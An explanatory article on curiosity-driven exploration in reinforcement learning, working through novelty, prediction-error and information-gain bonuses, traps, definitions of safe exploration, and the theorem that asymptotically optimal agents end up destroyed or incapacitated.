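# Curiosity-driven exploration and safe exploration: how they conflict and whether both can be had

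## What exploration bonuses reward and what makes exploration unsafe

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. Curiosity-driven exploration techniques give the agent an extra reward for encountering something new or learning something. Safe exploration keeps harm within a stated limit while the agent is learning, not only afterwards. The two aims conflict when some unfamiliar things are dangerous and the agent cannot tell beforehand which ones.

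At each step, the agent is in some state (a robot's position, or the picture on a game screen) and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected total reward. If what comes next depends only on the current state and action, then the states, actions, rewards and probabilities of passing from one state to the next together make up a Markov decision process.

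A reinforcement learning agent has to collect its own data. Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that has visited only a small part of its environment makes poor decisions because it knows too little, while one that keeps exploring forgoes reward it could already be collecting. If nearly every action brings some reward, occasional random actions are enough exploration. Exploration is harder when rewards are sparse. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, give the example of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent receives a reward only when it finds an object or reaches the exit of a room. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, ran their agent in a maze of nine rooms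 with a reward of 1 for finding a vest and 0 for everything else. From the farthest room, even an optimal policy needs about 350 steps. Until the agent first finds the vest by chance, every policy it tries scores zero, so it cannot use the reward to learn which policies are better.

A designer could write in smaller rewards along the way, but that takes expert knowledge and, as Aubret and colleagues warn, often produces unexpected errors. An exploration bonus, also called an intrinsic reward, avoids this because the agent computes it from its own experience. The agent then maximises the sum of the external reward rᵉ and the bonus rⁱ, with a weight β that sets how much the bonus counts:

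r = rᵉ + β·rⁱ

Once the exploration bonus and the external reward are added together, the learning algorithm treats them alike, so a large enough bonus can outweigh a real loss of external reward. An agent can even learn with no external reward. The one that Pathak and colleagues trained on *Super Mario Bros.* got across a good part of the first level on curiosity alone.

### Three bonuses

The simplest is the novelty bonus, which grows as the number of past visits to a state falls. If N(s) is the number of visits to state s, counting the present one, a common form is

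rⁱ = 1/√N(s)

so that the first visit earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. An older algorithm, R-MAX, uses a cruder switch: any transition the agent does not yet know well earns a bonus equal to the largest reward in the whole environment. Counting works for a small grid of squares. It breaks down for camera images, which hardly ever repeat exactly, so there the agent needs a statistical model of which states resemble which.

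A second bonus pays for error in predicting the next observation. The agent trains a model that takes the current state and action and forecasts what follows, and its reward is the size of the miss. In the version by Pathak and colleagues,

rⁱ = (η/2)·‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

where s′ is the next state, φ(s′) is a compressed description of it, φ̂(s′) is the forecast of that description and η is a scaling factor. The compression matters. A second network has to guess, from the descriptions of two successive states, which action the agent took in between, so it has no incentive to keep details that the agent's actions neither affect nor are affected by.

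The third bonus is information gain, and it rewards a change in belief where the second rewards a wrong forecast. Suppose the agent spreads probability w(ν) over the possible environments ν, and an observation changes these probabilities to w′(ν). The gain is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, taken from the new beliefs to the old:

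rⁱ = KL(w′ ‖ w) = Σ w′(ν)·ln[w′(ν)/w(ν)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. An observation that changes none of the probabilities scores zero, however surprising it looked.

### What a coin toss is worth

A coin of unknown bias makes the third formula concrete. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, work through essentially this case, with two slot-machine levers in place of the coin. Before the first toss the agent holds every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. That is the Beta(1, 1) distribution. Each head adds one to its first parameter and each tail adds one to its second, and the divergence after one more head is

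KL(Beta(a+1, b) ‖ Beta(a, b)) = ln[(a+b)/a] + ψ(a+1) − ψ(a+b+1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, and the only property we need is that ψ(n+1) = ψ(n) + 1/n. For a tail, a and b change places.

With a = b = 1, the first toss is worth ln 2 − 1/2, about 0.193 nats, whichever way the coin lands. After ten tosses split five and five, a = b = 6, and the next toss is worth ln 2 − (1/7 + 1/8 + … + 1/12), about 0.040 nats. After ten heads in a row, an eleventh head would be worth only 0.004 nats, while a tail would be worth 0.382. The average of these two values, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is, is about 0.035 nats.

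(Anyone who wants to check these numbers should start from the divergence above. Cohen and colleagues also print a combined formula for the expected gain of one step, and it appears to contain a slip: its first term reads ln(n+3), where n is the number of tosses so far, but their own divergence implies ln(n+2). As printed, it makes the first toss worth 0.599 nats, three times too much.)

### The noisy television

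The prediction-error bonus for the same fair coin is the squared error of the forecast. The best forecast is one half and each toss comes out as 0 or 1, so the squared error is always 0.25. The bonus is the same on the ten-thousandth toss, long after the information gain has fallen to nearly zero, so an agent rewarded only by prediction error could toss the coin forever.

That error combines two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty, here about the coin's bias, can be removed with more data. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the toss itself, which remains however much data the agent collects. The standard example is a television showing white noise, which Pathak and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. No model can predict the next frame, so the prediction error stays high. No frame repeats, so each one also counts as new under a naive visit count.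 Their own example is leaves moving in a breeze, which could occupy a curious agent for its whole life.

The compressed description was meant to solve this, and it does help with leaves, because the agent's actions don't affect them. It helps much less when the agent can trigger the noise itself. Hou, An and Du (2025) tested that case in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, using MountainCar, a small simulated driving task. They added a control that freezes the car and fills the agent's observation with random numbers. Averaged over five runs, the curiosity model of Pathak and colleagues visited 91 per cent of the state space without the noise control and 13 per cent with it. Presumably the compressed description keeps the noise because the agent's own action now causes it.

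One fix, proposed in *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), is to estimate the noise and subtract it from the error. Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress, the drop in expected error from one update of the model to the next. Both methods give the fair coin a reward of zero (0.25 less 0.25), as they should. In practice, the agent must first learn how noisy each thing is, and the noise misleads it in the meantime. In Hou and colleagues' own tests, the learning-progress agent lost 12 per cent of its coverage in the noisy version of MountainCar, the smallest loss of the seven methods compared, though four of the others covered more ground in the version without noise. In theory, information gain needs no such fix, but it requires the agent to keep a full probability distribution over possible environments, which takes a lot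 of computation and is hard to scale to images.

### Traps

A noisy television only wastes an agent's time, since the agent can still walk away from it. A trap is more serious because it is a state, or a group of states, from which the agent can never get back to the rest of the world. A crashed helicopter, for example, is in a trap. An environment without traps, in which every state can be reached from every other, is called ergodic. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe it as one where "any mistake can be forgiven eventually", and they criticize almost all exploration methods for assuming ergodicity as a harmless technicality. Most physical systems are not ergodic and would break before the agent had explored much.

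Textbooks also use "ergodic" in a stricter sense. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, quote a definition under which every fixed policy must keep visiting every state. A robot that can stay at home forever violates this condition. They consider it needlessly restrictive, because an agent can learn the best policy as long as it can leave bad states and get back to where the best policy would take it. Safety also depends on being able to escape bad states, so "ergodic" keeps its weaker meaning here.

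Traps also make average reward a misleading way to judge a policy. Baumann and colleagues imagine a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery, less one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where there is a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The detour takes 20 steps and carries no risk. The direct route has the higher expected reward per trip, about 89 points against 80. But a robot that always takes it has only about a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 trips, and its expected lifetime earnings are 8,910 points, even if it is allowed to run indefinitely. A robot that always takes the detour passes that total on its 112th trip and keeps earning.

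A trap's effect on learning is separate from its effect on reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about the environment, an agent guaranteed to learn to act optimally in any computable world ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Researchers mean different things when they call an agent safe. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to write a safety constraint and mentions several more. Most disputes about curiosity involve three ideas.

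On one reading, safe means that expected cost stays within a budget. The environment reports a cost c beside the reward, and the policy must satisfy

E[Σ c(s, a)] ≤ d

where the sum runs over an episode and d is the cost budget. A problem of this form is a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi and colleagues count it among the most popular formulations, partly because cost then has the same mathematical structure as reward and existing algorithms carry over. It is also quite permissive. Give the destruction of the delivery robot a cost of 1, treat each trip as an episode and set the budget at 0.01, and the route through the crowd is safe by definition, every day until the robot is gone.

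A stricter definition of safety requires the agent to avoid certain states with probability 1. This requirement can also be written as a limit on cost at every step. Researchers use it for planetary exploration and medical treatment, where good average safety is not enough. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes policies that stay within the limit once training has converged from those that stay within it during training, and only the latter count as safe exploration.

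Moldovan and Abbeel define safety by the ability to return. A policy is safe at level δ if, whenever someone calls the agent back, it can return with probability at least δ. They do not require certainty, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky sequence of events will break the machine. Their examples are a novice helicopter pilot who stays low enough to land safely by switching off, and a skier who avoids a valley with no lift out.

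Under this definition, a list of permitted states and actions cannot always separate safe policies from unsafe ones. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one take the same action in the same state. In another of their examples, the agent's way home is equally likely to be up or left. A way home exists in either case, but setting out is unsafe because no single plan for getting back works in both.

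Avoiding forbidden states and being able to return are separate requirements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tests them individually and together, using a simulated rover on a 120-by-70-metre patch of Mars with a crater and a hill. A rover that avoided dangerous slopes but did not check for a way back soon got stuck at a spot with no safe path to its next target. A rover that checked only for a way back classified every state as reachable, including the crater. The rover that met both requirements explored over 80 per cent of the area it could safely reach.

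### One quantity, two instructions

Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm uses the agent's beliefs about its environment to set both the exploration bonus, which can be almost any of the usual ones, and a correction to the estimated chance of getting home. The correction is zero for transitions the agent knows and more negative the less it knows about them.

Suppose an agent has two actions, each of which leads to one of two states. The agent knows that the first action is a fair coin flip between them. The second always leads to the same state, but the agent considers either one equally likely. For the first action, the information gain and the correction are both zero. Trying the second would reveal which state it leads to, an information gain of ln 2, or about 0.693 nats. Its correction is −0.5, on a scale where certain return counts as 1. The aleatoric uncertainty in the first action therefore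 affects neither quantity, while the epistemic uncertainty in the second makes the information gain positive and the correction negative. That uncertainty gives a curious agent a reason to try the second action and a cautious agent a reason to avoid it. This raises the question of whether a single agent can follow both the bonus and the correction without giving up some of what it could have learned.

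## How rewarding novelty draws agents towards danger

A novelty bonus depends only on how often the agent has visited a place. It can still draw the agent towards danger, because dangerous places are usually hard to reach and hard to survive for long, so the agent's visit counts there stay low. An agent might visit a safe room thousands of times and a cliff edge fewer than ten, in which case the edge keeps a high bonus long after the room's has become negligible.

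### A room and a ledge

Suppose a robot has visited a safe room 10,000 times and a ledge 4 times, and its bonus is 1/√N, where N is the number of visits it has already made. (The formula given earlier also counts the present visit, which changes the totals below by one.) The room is worth 1/√10,000 = 0.01 and the ledge 1/√4 = 0.5. Each visit to the ledge carries a 10 per cent chance of a fall, and a fall costs 1, so the expected cost of a visit is 0.1. An agent that looks one step ahead prefers the ledge as long as

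1/√N − 0.1 > 0.01

which means N < 1/0.11², or about 82.6. It keeps going back until the ledge has 83 visits. That takes 79 more visits, with about 8 falls along the way.

The 79 visits increase the reward the agent maximises by about 6.5, because they add about 14.4 in bonuses and the falls subtract 7.9. The same number of visits to the room would have added only 0.8. But if the first fall is final, the agent's chance of surviving all 79 visits is 0.9⁷⁹, or about 0.02 per cent, and it is more likely than not to have fallen by the seventh.

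A safer ledge can lead to more falls because the agent visits it more often. If the chance of falling is 1 per cent, the agent keeps visiting until N reaches 2,500. The risk per visit is ten times smaller, but the expected number of falls rises from 8 to 25 because the agent makes over thirty times as many visits. The number of visits also depends on how quickly the bonus shrinks. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier methods used 1/N as well as 1/√N. With 1/N, the agent stops visiting the original ledge after only six more visits, and its chance of surviving all six is 53 per cent.

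Raising the penalty for a fall to 4.9 or more would make the ledge no better than the room even at N = 4, provided the agent knows the chance of a fall. But after four visits there is a 66 per cent chance that it hasn't seen one. An agent that estimates the risk from its own experience would then put it at zero, and no penalty would keep it away.

Those visits teach the agent less and less about the ledge. Say the first four brought no fall and the next 79 brought eight. Using the coin formula from earlier, with falls and safe visits in place of heads and tails, the expected information gain from one more visit drops from 0.070 nats after the fourth visit to 0.006 after the 83rd, about twelvefold. The novelty bonus drops less than fivefold over the same visits, so it keeps the agent on the ledge well after most of the learning is over.

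Rewarding novelty can lead an agent to make an irreversible choice that leaves it knowing less. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) give a harmless example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*. A machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day, and at startup the agent picks one of two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the display off. Play mode keeps the display on and answers button presses with random digits and colours whose probabilities the agent already knows. A bonus for rarely seen observations favours play, because a blank display looks the same every time. Viteri and colleagues prove that over any run of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this bonus skips the inspection, and the agent can't go back to it later.

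### Skulls, laser gates and vanishing bridges

In 2018, Burda and colleagues saw something like the ledge problem in agents playing video games. They had designed a novelty bonus for camera images, called random network distillation, that uses two neural networks. The first, the target, has fixed random weights and turns each image into a list of numbers. The second, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers from the images the agent has collected so far. The bonus is the predictor's squared error, which is low for images that resemble many earlier ones and high for unfamiliar ones, so it acts as a rough visit count. The target always gives the same output for the same image, so the predictor never has to predict a random outcome.

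The agent did very well on *Montezuma's Revenge* by the standards of the time. Its mean score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player. It often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms.

The researchers also noticed that once an agent had collected all the external reward it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with things that could kill it. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates and stepped on and off bridges that periodically disappear. Agents did similar things in another game, *Pitfall!*. Burda and colleagues suggest that this "might be related" to how hard such states are to reach, which leaves them rare in the agent's experience compared with safe ones. This is the ledge mechanism, though they offer it only as a guess about behaviour they had observed. Motion may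 also account for some of the attraction, because a moving skull produces many slightly different images, as do gates and bridges that come and go.

Their plot of the bonus over the first episode in which the agent picked up a torch gives some support to the rarity explanation. Many of the spikes coincide with recognisable events, including four with the loss of a life and eight with a narrow escape from an enemy.

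### The bonus after "game over"

A reinforcement learning agent usually stops counting reward when an episode ends, so if it dies it loses everything it might have collected afterwards. Burda and colleagues applied this rule to the game's score but not to the novelty bonus. Their agent predicts the score it will earn before "game over" and, separately, the bonus it will earn in both this game and the next, then acts on the sum of the two.

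"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" gives several reasons for counting future novelty bonuses even after the agent dies. In a simulator, the agent can find new states in later games as well as in this one, so its estimate of future novelty should include them. Stopping the bonus at death can also leak information about the task, since in many games staying alive is most of what a player has to do. The paper also describes a player, Alice, who attempts a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she suspects is a secret room. The attempt will probably end her game. If her future reward were zero after a "game over", she might be too cautious to try, even though she would lose only the time it takes to replay the opening, which bores her by now. The score, however, should stop counting at death, because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

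In the experiments, the choice helped agents explore. Agents trained on the bonus alone found more rooms when the bonus continued past "game over", and one run found 21. When agents were also trained on the game's score, those with the continuing bonus still found more rooms, but their average score was about the same.

The ledge gives an idea of what this does to an agent's caution. Suppose the robot now trains in a simulator, where a fall ends the episode and the next one starts in the room. It also plans ahead, with each step's reward counting 1 per cent less than the one before, the discount that Burda and colleagues used for the bonus in most of their experiments. Staying in the room forever is then worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, if we ignore the slow decline of the room's own bonus. When the bonus stops at a fall, the agent prefers the ledge only while

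1/√N − 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.99 × 1 > 1

or N < 22.9, which means 19 more visits. When the bonus continues, a fall takes nothing away from it, and the agent again makes 79.

The second calculation is the right one for a simulator, where a fall only means a restart. On a real ledge the first fall is final, and the policy learned with the continuing bonus would have only the 0.02 per cent chance of surviving worked out above. The other policy would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving its 19 visits, which is much better but still bad. The bonus is largest on the earliest visits, which are just as dangerous as the later ones.

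### When dying is dull

Evidence on the other side comes from much the same team. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on a prediction-error bonus, with no external reward, in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also removed the signal that an episode had ended. With that signal, an agent given a reward of 1 for each step it survives can get a high score in some games, so a good result would be weak evidence about curiosity. Without it, death is to the agent just another transition between images, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

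In practice the agents learned to avoid dying. Death sent them back to the beginning of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well, so it earned them almost no bonus. The clearest case is *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. The longer a player keeps the ball going, the more irregular the remaining bricks become and the harder they are to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent can already predict well. A curious agent therefore stays alive and scores points without being rewarded for either. One version of the agent collected more game reward than random play in 75 per cent of the Atari games.

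An agent can avoid death and still seek danger. The agent that repeatedly jumps over a skull in *Montezuma's Revenge* mostly survives. If near-misses earn a high novelty reward and dying means replaying familiar parts of the game, the best policy is to stay close to danger and get good at surviving it. That may be fine in the game, but on a real ledge the agent would have to learn this skill by falling.

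This deterrent depends heavily on the agent being reset after it dies. The agent learns that death is dull by dying and seeing the restart. Burda and colleagues typically ran 128 copies of each environment in parallel, so a death interrupted only one of them. A robot at the bottom of a ravine gets no restart, so it learns nothing from its fall. *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) uses a grid world with a similar fatal danger, lava, as well as slippery ice, and its results are relevant to the case for changing the drive itself.

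The start also has to be familiar, as it is in *Breakout*, where the wall is the same every time. Many newer test environments generate a new layout for each episode, so the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Dying there takes the agent somewhere new, so an agent with a novelty bonus would have less reason to avoid dying, and possibly a reason to seek it once it had seen the interesting parts of the current layout.

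Even where both conditions hold, the deterrent has little to do with harm, because the agent's bonus falls only when it loses the chance to see something new. If a technician carries a robot back to its charging station after every accident, the return offers equally little novelty whether the robot bumped into a wall or knocked someone down the stairs.

### Bonuses for changing the environment

Some exploration bonuses reward the agent for what it does to its surroundings, which creates a different problem. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, use the compressed description φ from the curiosity model of Pathak and colleagues, but they reward the distance between the present description and the next, not the forecasting error:

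rⁱ = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N_ep(s′)

Here N_ep(s′) is the number of times the agent has visited the new state during the current episode. Dividing by its square root stops the agent from earning a large bonus by switching back and forth between the same two states.

Raileanu and Rocktäschel measured the size of this bonus for different actions in a maze of rooms joined by doors. The average bonus was 0.049 for opening a door, 0.018 for moving forward and 0.007 for turning. The bonus of Pathak and colleagues was between 0.005 and 0.006 for each of the three actions, and that of random network distillation was about 0.003. The larger bonus for opening doors greatly helped exploration. In ten-room mazes with a new layout every episode and no external reward, the agent explored all the rooms. A count-based agent reached only the fourth room, an agent using random network distillation the third, and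 one using the bonus of Pathak and colleagues the second.

A side-effect penalty works in the opposite direction. In its simplest form, it subtracts something from the reward in proportion to how much the agent has changed its surroundings, so that a robot sent to fetch a cup doesn't break a vase on the way. Suppose it used the same distance as the bonus, with weight λ against the bonus's weight β. Leaving out the visit count, the two would add up to

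(β − λ)·‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖

and the agent would either seek every change or avoid every change, depending on which weight was larger. A designer could measure the two differently, for example by comparing the world with what it would have been had the agent done nothing. But opening a door and smashing one are both large changes by that standard too. To keep the first and prevent the second, the agent needs some information about which changes people mind, and neither term supplies it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel acknowledge the gap. They leave it to future research to separate desirable from undesirable kinds of impact, and they mention safety as a reason for doing so.

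The bonuses also differ in how long they last. The 1/√N bonus eventually stops drawing the robot to the ledge. The impact bonus uses a visit count that restarts every episode, and Raileanu and Rocktäschel found that it was still substantial after 100 million frames of training, long after the other bonuses had fallen to very low values. They count this as an advantage because the agent always has a signal to follow. But if the bonus rewards a harmful change, the agent has a reason to cause that change again in every episode.

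### Counting violations with and without a bonus

The direct test would be to train the same agent with and without an exploration bonus, in a setting where mistakes do harm, and count the mistakes. Experiments from 2026 approach the question in several ways, and their results don't all agree.

In one of them, pressure to explore reduced mistakes. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents built on language models that lose a little reward whenever they see an observation again, which is a novelty bonus in reverse. Violations were actions that the environment didn't allow at that moment. The penalty roughly halved the number of violations after the first in each episode, from 9.87 to 4.65 on one set of tasks and from 10.12 to 5.09 on another. The explanation resembles the one for *Breakout*. Repeating a failed action reveals nothing new, so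 a curious agent stops doing it. But these violations were only invalid moves, and the count leaves out the first one in each episode, which is the one that might teach the agent something and the only one that matters when a mistake is permanent.

A spacecraft-docking experiment in *SCoCaT* (2026) tested a bonus for success instead of novelty. The training method enforced a speed limit by reducing the future reward that an agent could expect after breaking it. When the researchers added a bonus for being in the docking corridor to the same stream of reward, the agent spent at least as much time there as before, but kept to its constraints much less well. It received the bonus even when speeding, which partly offset the reduction in future reward. A novelty bonus added to a penalised reward could offset the penalty in the same way, as it does on the ledge.

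If dangerous states stay unfamiliar, novelty might also serve as a warning. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tests this by adding the random network distillation error as an extra cost in a simulated task called FormulaOne. The novelty signal stayed small throughout training, and by the end every run exceeded its cost budget at both difficulty levels. This is weak evidence, since the comparison with the main method changed three components at once and the researchers didn't check whether novelty and danger rose together from step to step. Still, it is a reminder that the ledge argument applies to dangers the agent seldom meets, because an agent that keeps running into the same hazard gets used to it without becoming safer.

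In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested novelty bonuses on agents that had to cross a grid along an invisible path. A step off the path counted as a fall and sent the agent back, but the path didn't move, so an agent that remembered its falls could work out the route. They ran each of six network designs, five of them with memory, ten times with no bonus and ten times with each of two novelty bonuses.

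With a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no penalty for falling, the networks with memory succeeded in 14 to 20 per cent of attempts without a bonus. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 of a point per fall. The best possible policy stayed the same, since an agent that knows the path never falls, but without a bonus every network's success rate dropped to zero. For the last 80 per cent of training, the median number of falls per episode was also zero, and the agents wandered among tiles they already knew to be safe until time ran out. They were perfect by a count of falls but never learned the path. Adding either bonus raised the success rate to between 55 and 59 per cent for the two strongest designs, and to between 13 and 31 per cent for the other three with memory.

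Malegaonkar and colleagues conclude that the bonus works by breaking the stagnation and doesn't need to exceed the penalty. One of their bonuses averaged 2.6 times the penalty per step and the other only 0.3 times, and the better networks recovered with both. But the averages may be misleading, because the agent receives the smaller bonus only on its first visit to something new. That bonus could therefore still exceed the penalty when the agent steps onto an untested tile. If so, the result would fit the one-step comparison on the ledge.

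An agent can hardly find an invisible path without sometimes stepping off it, so the agents that succeeded with the bonus must have fallen along the way. With each fall, an agent lost its position and less than a hundredth of a point. If the first fall had been final, no agent could have learned the path this way.

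## The argument that complete learning ends in destruction

The trouble with the invisible path also arises in other tasks. Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem that covers any agent certain to eventually act optimally, however it explores, with or without an exploration bonus.

The agent in the theorem runs once, without episodes or restarts. At each step it picks an action and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. It assumes only that its environment is computable, meaning that a program could work out the probability of whatever comes next. Such an environment may contain traps, change its rules over time or never repeat a situation.

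### What it means to act optimally in the end

The theorem concerns two standards that Lattimore and Hutter defined in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Write V(h) for the value of the agent's policy after a history h. This is the reward the agent can expect from then on, with later rewards counting less and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Write V*(h) for the highest value that any policy could have after the same history. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

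V*(h) − V(h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history grows. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over its life so far goes to 0.

Suppose one lever pays out with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. Under the strong standard, the agent's chance of pulling the better lever must approach 1. Under the weak standard, the agent may keep returning to the worse lever forever, even for long stretches, provided the share of its time spent there approaches zero.

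Both standards compare the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so past mistakes hardly count against it. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) mentions an agent that kills itself on the first step and gets a reward of 0 whatever it does afterwards. No policy could do better from there, so the agent counts as asymptotically optimal.

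### The theorem

The theorem needs one assumption about the true environment, that no course of action leads to near-maximal reward forever. Cohen and colleagues call this assumption No Heaven. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, as long as it doesn't receive it nearly all the time.

Under this assumption, if the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable kind of situation from which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε. A nearly identical theorem holds for weakly optimal agents, except that an event counts as accessible only if those situations take up a positive share of the agent's time.

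Here the event is the agent's destruction, a term Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave undefined because the proof works for any definition. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, or that the agent's actions no longer affect anything. The agent then either destroys itself or, after some point, never again has a recognisable chance to do so, which they call incapacitation. A chess program that cannot destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense, but for a person or an autopilot, being unable to do so would mean a huge loss of capacity. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that even a pen gives a patient the means of self-destruction.

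"Incapacitated" may sometimes be too harsh a word. An agent that kept improving its armour, so that even its worst mistake became less and less likely to be fatal, would also satisfy the theorem. But the definition covers any computable plan, including deliberately walking into a furnace. An agent that could never again destroy itself, even on purpose, would probably have to be very confined.

The theorem also holds for other events. For example, if the agent keeps having opportunities to burn down the laboratory, it will eventually do so or lose the opportunity, so the people around the agent have as much reason to worry as its owner. In an environment without traps, destruction is never accessible, so the theorem is harmless.

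### Why the agent has to try everything

The first half of the proof shows that the agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often, from every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose instead that the agent keeps returning to a ledge but jumps off only ten times. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one until the eleventh jump and gives the maximum reward forever after that. If a program can simulate the real environment, a slightly longer program that also counts jumps can simulate the second, so the second is among the environments in which the agent must do well.

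Because the agent never makes the eleventh jump, its whole life is the same in both environments. But in the second, it passes up a value of 1 every time it stands on the ledge, while its own value stays some distance below 1 by the No Heaven assumption. The gap between V* and V therefore does not shrink to zero, which contradicts the assumption that the agent is asymptotically optimal. The same contradiction follows if it stops after a thousand jumps or a million. Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from a single move to a sequence of moves by adding one move at a time.

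The second half is short. If destruction stays accessible, there is a plan that destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time it is carried through, and the agent carries it through infinitely often. After n separate attempts,

P(survival) ≤ (1 − ε)ⁿ

which goes to 0. With ε at one in a thousand, the agent is more likely dead than alive after 693 attempts and has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 4,603.

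The argument holds even if the agent thinks heaven is unlikely. An asymptotically optimal agent must approach optimal behavior in every computable environment, however far-fetched, so it has to investigate remote possibilities as well as probable ones. One of the paper's authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

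The argument needs the No Heaven assumption because an agent that already earns nearly the maximum reward has almost nothing to gain by looking for something better, so it can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that all the asymptotically optimal agents known when they wrote try everything even where the assumption fails.

### Agents that explore for information

An agent that values information instead of novelty might avoid this outcome, because it should lose interest sooner. The novelty bonus kept the robot on its ledge after most of the learning was over.

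The purest case is the knowledge-seeking agent, whose only goal is to explore its world completely. Orseau proposed it in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) describe a version that handles random environments by maximising expected information gain. They show that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it doesn't take, is not attracted to noise and avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps.

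A curiosity-driven agent has a reason to avoid traps, since an agent stuck in one can learn nothing about the rest of the world. But the reason presumably weakens as the rest of the world becomes familiar. Suppose a door is equally likely to lead to a room or a trap. The agent would gain about 0.7 nats by opening it and finding out which. If the agent has another 10 nats to learn elsewhere, it would lose 5 of them on average by opening the door now, so it should leave the door until later. Once it has learned everything else, it would lose no information by being trapped, and the door is the only source of information remaining.

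Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, is the agent that Cohen, Catt and Hutter introduced in 2019. It wants reward, but the prospect of learning distracts it. It considers expeditions, which are plans of m steps chosen for the greatest expected information gain, and at each step it follows a given expedition with probability

ρ = min{ 1/(m²(m+1)), η·G }

where G is the expected gain from the whole expedition and η is a constant. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than 1. One-step expeditions get at most half of the agent's time, for example, and two-step expeditions at most a sixth. Inq decides afresh at every step whether to continue, because long expeditions that it could not abandon would keep ruining its performance.

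The total information Inq can expect to gain over its life is finite, so its probability of exploring goes to 0. As it does, Inq comes to predict the results of any plan of fixed length almost perfectly, including plans it isn't following, so its value approaches the optimum. Nobody had previously found a strongly asymptotically optimal agent for all computable environments, and Lattimore and Hutter had shown that no deterministic agent could be one. Inq avoids this limit because it decides at random whether to explore, which lets its probability of exploring approach 0 without its ever stopping for good.

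### Why fading exploration is still fatal

An agent's probability of exploring can fall to 0 slowly enough that the number of times it explores still grows without limit. If it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores about 7 times in the first thousand steps, 14 in the first million and 21 in the first billion.

Suppose each exploration is a visit to the ledge from earlier, with a 10 per cent chance of a fatal fall. The agent has about a 47 per cent chance of surviving the first thousand steps, 24 per cent for the first million and 12 per cent for the first billion, and this chance keeps falling towards zero. An agent that explores with probability 1/t² has about an 84 per cent chance of surviving forever. But it explores only 1.6 times on average, and with probability 1 it eventually stops exploring, after which it can no longer discover that it was wrong.

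A finite amount of information can sustain infinitely many explorations. For a one-step expedition, Inq's probability of exploring is proportional to what it expects to learn by exploring. The information it expects to collect at that step is the probability multiplied by that amount, so it is proportional to the square of the probability. The squares of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on add up to about 1.64, while the numbers themselves add up to infinity. Inq learns less from each exploration than from the last, but the ledge remains just as dangerous.

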